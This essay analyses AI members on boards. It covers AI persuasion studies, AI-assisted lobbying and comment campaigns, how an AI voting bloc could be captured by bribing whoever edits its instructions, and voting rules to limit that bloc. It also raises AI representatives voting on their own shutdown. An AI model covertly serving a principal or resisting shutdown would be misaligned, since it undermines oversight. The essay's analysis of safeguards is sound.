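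Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

In the experiment, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when their partner gave them false information. A committee might therefore reduce an AI lobbyist's advantage by limiting the length of submissions and asking someone to check the main claims. The experiment supports the length limit only for live chat, because a committee has more time to read a written submission.

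In another test by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would matter less to a lobbyist who speaks to a committee a few days before a vote than to a political party trying to change voters' minds permanently.

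Directors also differ from the people in the experiment, who were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with nothing depending on their answers. A director may know a human lobbyist well, and will often know the subject. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the policy, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Directors might also discount an argument because it came from an AI, as one of the seniors in the study by Lee and colleagues did. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

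All the targets in these experiments were people, so the results can't show whether an AI member is easier or harder to persuade. An AI member could check 37 claims against the board's papers faster than any director, but it might also give too much weight to the side that supplied more claims. Researchers could test this by giving AI members the same case with different numbers of true and false claims.

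### AI in public consultations

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued that AI might replace people in democratic processes through lobbying, for example by writing comments to regulators and letters to newspapers (*How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, Schneier on Security). They expected this to strengthen those who already had influence (*How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

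Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying* describes a system that would both mass-produce letters and work out which legislators to target. It argues that the combination matters because letters achieve little if they go to the wrong people. Such a system could be hard to detect if it only advised human lobbyists. Schneier on Security's *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025) reviews *Rewiring Democracy*, a book by the same writers, and describes their idea that AI could identify which politicians' campaigns lobbyists should fund. In the contest between the supplier and its rival, both sides knew exactly what each member would accept, but real lobbyists have to guess, so good predictions would let them avoid overpaying.

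In Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier also describe an AI assistant that could draft small changes to the text of laws and predict how likely a human reader would be to notice their real effect. An AI member that read every draft closely might catch these changes, unless it ran on the same model as the assistant and overlooked the same things.

A dispute in California shows how hard it can be to establish what AI did in a real campaign. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted seven to five against proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, more than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agenda items normally attract fewer than ten comments.

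The headline of *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, goes further than the article's evidence. The reporters could not establish how the campaign had used AI. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but its spokeswoman would not comment on that. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, a court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign.

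It is also unclear how many of the comments were genuine. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, a response rate of about 4 per cent would account for all the messages. The agency wrote to roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. Those three replies are serious, but they don't show that three-fifths of the comments were false, because people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to answer. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the comments.

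Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that campaigners asked prosecutors to investigate possible fraud. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request in March 2026. The Sierra Club had supported the rules and sent the officials' letter.

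The case fits the part of Sanders and Schneier's warning about mass-produced messages, but the reports contain no evidence that AI chose which board members to target. The case also shows why a body should be careful if it asks an AI member to summarise public opinion. A summary reporting 20,000 objections and a handful of messages in support would accurately describe the messages received but might badly mislead the board. The agency is considering checking that each comment comes from a person. That would stop fully automated messages but not letters that a campaign writes for real supporters to send.

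### Are AI members harder to corrupt?

AI members are probably harder to lobby in one respect, because bribes and threats may not work on a system with no personal stake. But an outsider still has a reason to offer something, and the natural target is whoever can change the AI member's vote. On the board of nine, suppose the supplier faces the same rival with $60,000, and nobody can buy the three AI votes. Winning costs the supplier $180,000 if the AI members always vote no and $72,000 if they always vote yes. A person who could secretly change their instructions would therefore be worth up to $108,000 to the supplier. If all nine directors were human, each would receive only $12,000.

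Such a person may also have less to lose than a director. Dal Bó separates the harm that a bad decision does to a committee member from the harm of being seen to vote for it, such as guilt or a damaged reputation. If each of the three neighbours valued that second harm at $1,000, the developer would have to pay them $3,000 in total instead of three cents. An employee who edits an AI member's instructions casts no vote and isn't named in the minutes, so fear of exposure will deter them only if somebody is likely to discover the change.

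Approaching one person also carries less risk of being reported than approaching several. If each person who receives an improper offer has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, a lobbyist who approaches three directors runs a 49 per cent risk that at least one will. If one employee configures all three AI members, the lobbyist needs to approach only that employee, and the risk is 20 per cent.

The claim that AI members are harder to corrupt is strongest when no single person can change how they vote. A body could require two people to approve any change to an AI member's instructions, record who made each change, and freeze the instructions before the meeting papers arrive. It could also apply its rules on gifts and conflicts of interest to everyone who configures the system, including the supplier's staff. Human directors are harder to protect in this way because nobody can log everything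 that has influenced them.

Publishing the AI members' instructions would make secret changes easier to notice, but it would also help lobbyists rehearse. To keep lobbyists from seeing the instructions in time, a body could publish only a digital fingerprint of them before the vote and the full text afterwards. Lobbyists could still use that text to prepare for the next meeting unless the body had rewritten the instructions by then.

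## Which voting rules limit an AI bloc's power

Logs and two-person approval make an AI bloc harder to capture, but anyone who captures it still gets all its votes. A body can also change its voting rule so that those votes decide fewer proposals. The example board has six people and three AI members that always vote the same way, and its quota is five votes. The six people can vote in 64 ways, and the table shows the result of each under three rules. "Bloc decides" means a proposal passes if the bloc votes yes and fails if it votes no.

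| People voting yes | Voting patterns | No added rule | Four of the six people must also agree | All copies share one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 7 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 15 | Bloc decides | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | 20 | Bloc decides | Fails | Bloc decides |
| 4 | 15 | Bloc decides | Bloc decides | Passes |
| 5 or 6 | 7 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With no added rule, the bloc is pivotal in 50 of the 64 patterns of human votes, as before. The bloc can vote for or against in each pattern, which makes 128 cases. A proposal passes in one of the two cases for each of the 50 patterns where the bloc is pivotal, and in both cases for each of the 7 patterns where five or six people support it. That makes 50 + 14 = 64 cases, so half of all random proposals pass.

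### Requiring a human majority

Under a double majority, a proposal needs a majority of all nine members and a majority of the six people. The bloc is pivotal only when exactly four people vote yes, which happens in 15 of the 64 ways they can vote. A person is pivotal when the bloc and exactly three of the other five people vote yes (10 patterns), or when the bloc votes no and exactly four of the other five vote yes (5 patterns). That is also 15 of 64 patterns, so each person has as much voting power as the whole bloc.

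The drawback of the double majority is that a proposal passes in only 15 + 14 = 29 of the 128 voting patterns, or 23 per cent. If six people voted without AI members, it would pass in 44 of 128. The double majority is stricter because the bloc can still stop a proposal that four people support, although it can no longer help two or three people to pass one. This suits a body that wants its AI members mainly as a check on bad proposals. It would be a poor choice for a body whose status quo is expensive, such as a board that has to vote to replace failing equipment.

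The coin-toss assumption overstates how many proposals the double majority blocks on boards that approve nearly everything. If each person and the bloc have a 90 per cent chance of supporting any proposal, the double majority lowers the share that pass only from 98.9 to 97.4 per cent. A milder version would require support from three of the six people instead of four. With coin-toss votes, 49 of the 128 voting patterns would then pass a proposal, but the bloc would be pivotal in 35 of the 64 ways the six people can vote.

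### One vote for all copies

If all copies of a model share one vote, the board works like the earlier one with six people, one AI member and a quota of four. Each voter is pivotal in 20 of the 64 ways the other six can vote, and half of all proposals pass. The bloc changes the outcome only when the people split three to three, so the rule makes the AI system a tie-breaker on this board. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, presents tie-breaking as an attraction of an AI director.

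Four people who agree can now pass or stop any proposal, however the bloc votes, whereas under the double majority they could stop a proposal but might not be able to pass one. This matters if a body wants people to be able to overrule its AI members. South Africa's King V Code of corporate governance requires human oversight and override mechanisms for AI, according to Bizcommunity's *King V and the Companies Act*. That requirement covers companies' use of AI in general and does not prescribe a voting rule.

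A rule that gives all copies of a model a single vote has to define a copy. A supplier could retrain a model slightly, give it a new name and claim another vote. Kim and colleagues also found that some models from different companies make almost identical errors. A body could instead test its AI members on old proposals that divided people, and merge the votes of any that nearly always agree. But it would have to choose a threshold for agreement, and a principal could tune its systems to disagree during the test.

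Allowing each principal only one AI vote would stop a principal who controls three different models from casting three votes, but it would not stop three principals who bought the same model from casting one each. Neither a per-principal limit nor a per-model limit is easy to enforce in a DAO with anonymous accounts. A DAO can more easily cap the votes it delegates from its own treasury, as L2BEAT asked Arbitrum to consider doing with Event Horizon's pool.

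### Changing who takes part

Observer seats give an AI bloc no votes, but directors may still follow its advice. In English law, the Companies Act 2006 offers some protection by requiring each director to exercise independent judgement. A director who simply follows an AI model risks breaching that duty, according to Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making*. A breach would be hard to prove if the director had read the board papers and could give reasons for agreeing.

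Heminway points out that directors already rely on public AI tools not customised for board decisions, and asks how different that is from having an artificial director. One difference is that colleagues can hear and question an AI observer's advice, while a director who consults a private assistant need not tell anyone what it recommended. The International Bar Association reports that the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed a virtual adviser called Alice Ing to its board in 2024.

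A human quorum, which requires a minimum number of people to be present, can stop an AI bloc from gaining a majority when few people attend. AI members can attend every meeting, so if only those present are counted and two people attend with the three AI members, the bloc has three of the five votes. If at least three people must attend, the bloc always needs at least one human supporter. If five must attend, it needs two, as it does when everyone attends, but any two people can then prevent a decision by staying away. A fixed quota of five votes avoids this problem, though every absence then has the same effect as a vote against the proposal.

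Recusal means that a member sits out a vote because of a conflict of interest. If the company that supplies the three AI members is bidding for a contract, all three should sit out. The charter also has to lower the quota when they do, because the six human members would pass only 11 per cent of random proposals if it stayed at five, compared with 34 per cent if it fell to four. Without that change, the recusal might help a supplier's rival more than a fair vote would.

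The principal's interest is also hard to define. A government that controls an AI member of a state fund has some interest in nearly everything the fund does, so making the AI member sit out every such decision would turn it into an observer. A narrower rule could exclude it only from decisions about contracts with the supplier, its own seat, and matters in which anyone who can change its instructions has a financial stake.

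### Variety, disclosure and secrecy

Using a different model for each AI seat is meant to break up the bloc. If the three AI members did vote independently, about 31 per cent of random proposals would pass under a double majority, compared with 23 per cent when the AI members vote as a bloc. A proposal backed by exactly four people needs just one AI vote, and the chance that at least one of three independent members supports it is seven-eighths.

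Real models are unlikely to be that independent. The body would also have to buy and check three systems, and might have to accept a weaker one for variety. Three models acting for the same principal could still vote as a bloc.

Disclosing the AI members' instructions, and every change to them, would help reveal that kind of control. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create companies run by an AI agent, has a much weaker disclosure rule. The company's operating agreement would have to summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the owner could change any of these without amending the agreement as long as the summary remained correct.

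If the summary describes "a language model trained to assess suppliers", the owner could retrain the model to favour one supplier and the description would still be accurate. A mixed body would need a stricter rule, requiring that members see each change and its date before the next vote. The drawback, as with published instructions, is that lobbyists may learn more about which arguments to rehearse.

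Members would also need to know which record to trust. The Chartered Governance Institute's November 2026 guidance, *Digital Boardroom Governance*, raises this question for meetings whose recording, transcript and approved minutes differ. The charter could say whether an AI member's saved output or the signed ballot prevails if the two differ.

A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy, but it also prevents the other members from checking whether an AI member followed its instructions, or whether three supposedly different systems always vote alike. A body could publish only the AI members' votes, but a buyer could then pay their principal after seeing that they voted as agreed, which would make the AI votes the safest to buy. Showing the AI votes only to an auditor independent of the principal would avoid this.

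### Choosing the proposer at random

Choosing the proposer at random prevents the chair, or an AI member that drafts quickly, from making every proposal, but it doesn't change anyone's voting power. The bloc proposes a third of the time if the body draws by seat and a seventh of the time if it draws by model. Either way, the draw may pick a member with no useful idea while another member with a better proposal has to wait.

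In the Baron-Ferejohn model, letting only people propose would transfer the AI bloc's bargaining power to whichever person was proposing. A member that can never propose expects to receive nothing, so a human proposer can get the bloc's three votes without giving it any money. If the six people have a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer needs to pay just one other person 0.15 of the money and keeps 0.85. With no AI members, the proposer would have to pay three people and would keep only 0.55. An AI member instructed to refuse lopsided divisions could prevent this, but only if the proposer needed its vote.

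### What lawmakers and companies have tried

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would exclude AI members altogether. An AI system could not serve as a director, officer or manager of any legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. The bill does not forbid AI systems from giving advice, and it implies that they may, since it makes the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system's recommendation causes. It might still prevent an AI system from holding a formal observer seat, if a court treated that as a "similar role" under the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives still listed the bill as in committee in April 2026.

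Voiding an appointment could also open past decisions to challenge. On the board of nine, 35 of the 64 voting patterns that pass a proposal include only two or three human supporters. If a court held that the AI members had never been on the board, and that decisions had needed a majority of the six humans, any decision passed with one of those 35 patterns could be challenged. A board that already used a double majority would not face this problem, because everything it passed would have had at least four human votes.

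Under the Delaware draft, by contrast, an AI company would have no board on which people and AI systems vote together. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the proposal awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. It would start as a 30-month trial, with individual tests generally limited to 24 months.

The draft's most useful voting rule is for the human committee that would oversee the trial. The committee would have ten voting members and four state legislators without a vote. A quorum would require a majority of the ten voting members, and so would a decision. A mixed body could use the same wording for AI observers, since it makes clear that they don't count towards the quorum or the majority needed for a decision.

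The Hong Kong investment fund Deep Knowledge Ventures tried a different arrangement long before either bill. In 2014 it appointed an AI system called Vital and gave it voting rights on investments, according to the International Bar Association. Best Lawyers reports that the fund said it made no investment without Vital's approval, which in effect gave the AI a veto. If the board of six people and an AI bloc required both the bloc's approval and a human majority, only 22 of 128 random proposals would pass. The bloc would be pivotal in 22 of 64 patterns of human votes, more often than under either rule in the first table. A veto may make sense for a fund that can always decline an investment, but it is harder to justify for a board that also has to approve budgets.

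### No vote without someone to answer for it

Representative Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, wants courts to be able to hold a human responsible instead of "some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). His bill would also void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. People who share this view will generally prefer observer seats for AIs.

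They may have less reason to object to a double majority, because every proposal that passes has the support of at least four people who can explain and answer for it. The objection still applies to proposals that the AI members block, since inaction can also do harm. If four people vote to repair a dangerous building and the bloc stops them, no one who cast the deciding votes can be held to account. The body could let four people override the bloc in such cases, though the bloc's votes would then be largely advisory.

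Delaware's draft is meant to provide accountability without a human decision-maker. It would presume that an AI agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require the company to hold minimum capital. The owner would generally not be liable for the company's debts. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the possible harm (*‘Not putting brakes on’*). Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, replied to such concerns that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

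A mixed body could adopt the capital requirement by requiring the supplier of an AI member to post a bond. Injured shareholders could then collect damages, but the bond would not require anyone to explain the AI member's vote.

### A limited vote that improves decisions

Others think an AI system should vote if this leads to better decisions. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, argues that American law should stop requiring directors to be natural persons, partly because AI directors could be useful in ways that people cannot. Resnick (2026), in *The Independence Illusion*, gives a more specific reason, arguing that directors cannot judge their colleagues independently when they belong to the same social circles and owe their seats to management.

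Resnick's main example is the payments company Block, whose board approved a $300 million purchase of Tidal, a struggling music-streaming service. Tidal's owner, Jay-Z, was a friend of Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey. A court called the purchase a terrible business decision by all accounts but dismissed the shareholders' suit, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director under Delaware law. An AI director would have no friendship to protect, and Resnick argues that people could audit and correct its biases.

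Resnick's argument has a weakness, because whoever can correct an AI director can also bias it. If Dorsey's staff had written the instructions, an AI director might have followed his wishes more reliably than a friend would. The argument therefore depends on rules about disclosure, recusal and who may change the system. It also depends on the AI's vote being able to affect the outcome, since one dissenting vote would not stop a purchase that most directors supported.

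The best voting rule depends on which mistakes the body most wants to avoid. The table uses the earlier example, in which each person is right 70 per cent of the time, as is the AI system, and its three copies always agree.

| Rule | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Double majority | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| One vote for all copies | 87.4% | 87.4% |
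| Observer seats, advice ignored | 74.4% | 93.0% |

The double majority rejects more bad proposals than the other rules, but it also rejects more than a third of the good ones. A body that approves irreversible sales might accept that, while one that awards small research grants probably should not. Someone who thinks the AI system is much more accurate than the human members could still defend giving it three votes.

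Zhaoyi Li's proposal for artificial directors requires AI members to be a minority of the board, but that is not enough to limit a bloc. On a board of five people and four identical AI members, the bloc would decide the outcome in 30 of the 32 ways the people could vote. A legislature that adopted her plan would also need to limit AI seats to one or two, or give all copies a single vote.

### Representation for AI systems themselves

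A third case for an AI vote would rest on the interests of AI systems, if they have any. Rhee (2024) comes close to this case in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* He argues that an AI that acquired self-awareness and agency would be a person in the philosophical sense, and that the law could recognise it as one, as it already recognises companies. Such an AI could then serve as a director. But he is asking whether an AI could manage a firm in its own right, which is a separate question from whether it has interests to represent. A system might have interests that deserve protection and still be a poor judge of acquisitions, and a good manager need not be there to represent itself.

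The Ohio bill would declare all AI systems nonsentient under state law. That would give courts a clear rule, but passing the bill would not make the declaration true, and there is no generally accepted test that could confirm it for every future system.

An AI member meant to represent its own wishes would need different rules from one meant to advise. If its principal could rewrite its instructions before a vote, the vote would express the principal's wishes instead. The member would therefore need some protection from its principal, which people worried about accountability would be reluctant to give it.

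Copying would also be harder to deal with. If each running copy had interests of its own, a single vote for all copies might underrepresent them, but a vote for each would reward whoever made the most copies. Giving AI systems a fixed number of seats, however many copies existed, would avoid rewarding copying, and nobody would have to decide how many separate beings there were.

An AI representative could vote only on matters that directly affect AI systems, such as whether to shut one down, and observe the rest. Alternatively, a human guardian could cast the vote for it, much as an adult may act for a child. Courts could hold the guardian responsible, but the guardian would first have to find out the system's preferences, and its answers might depend on how its developer had trained it.
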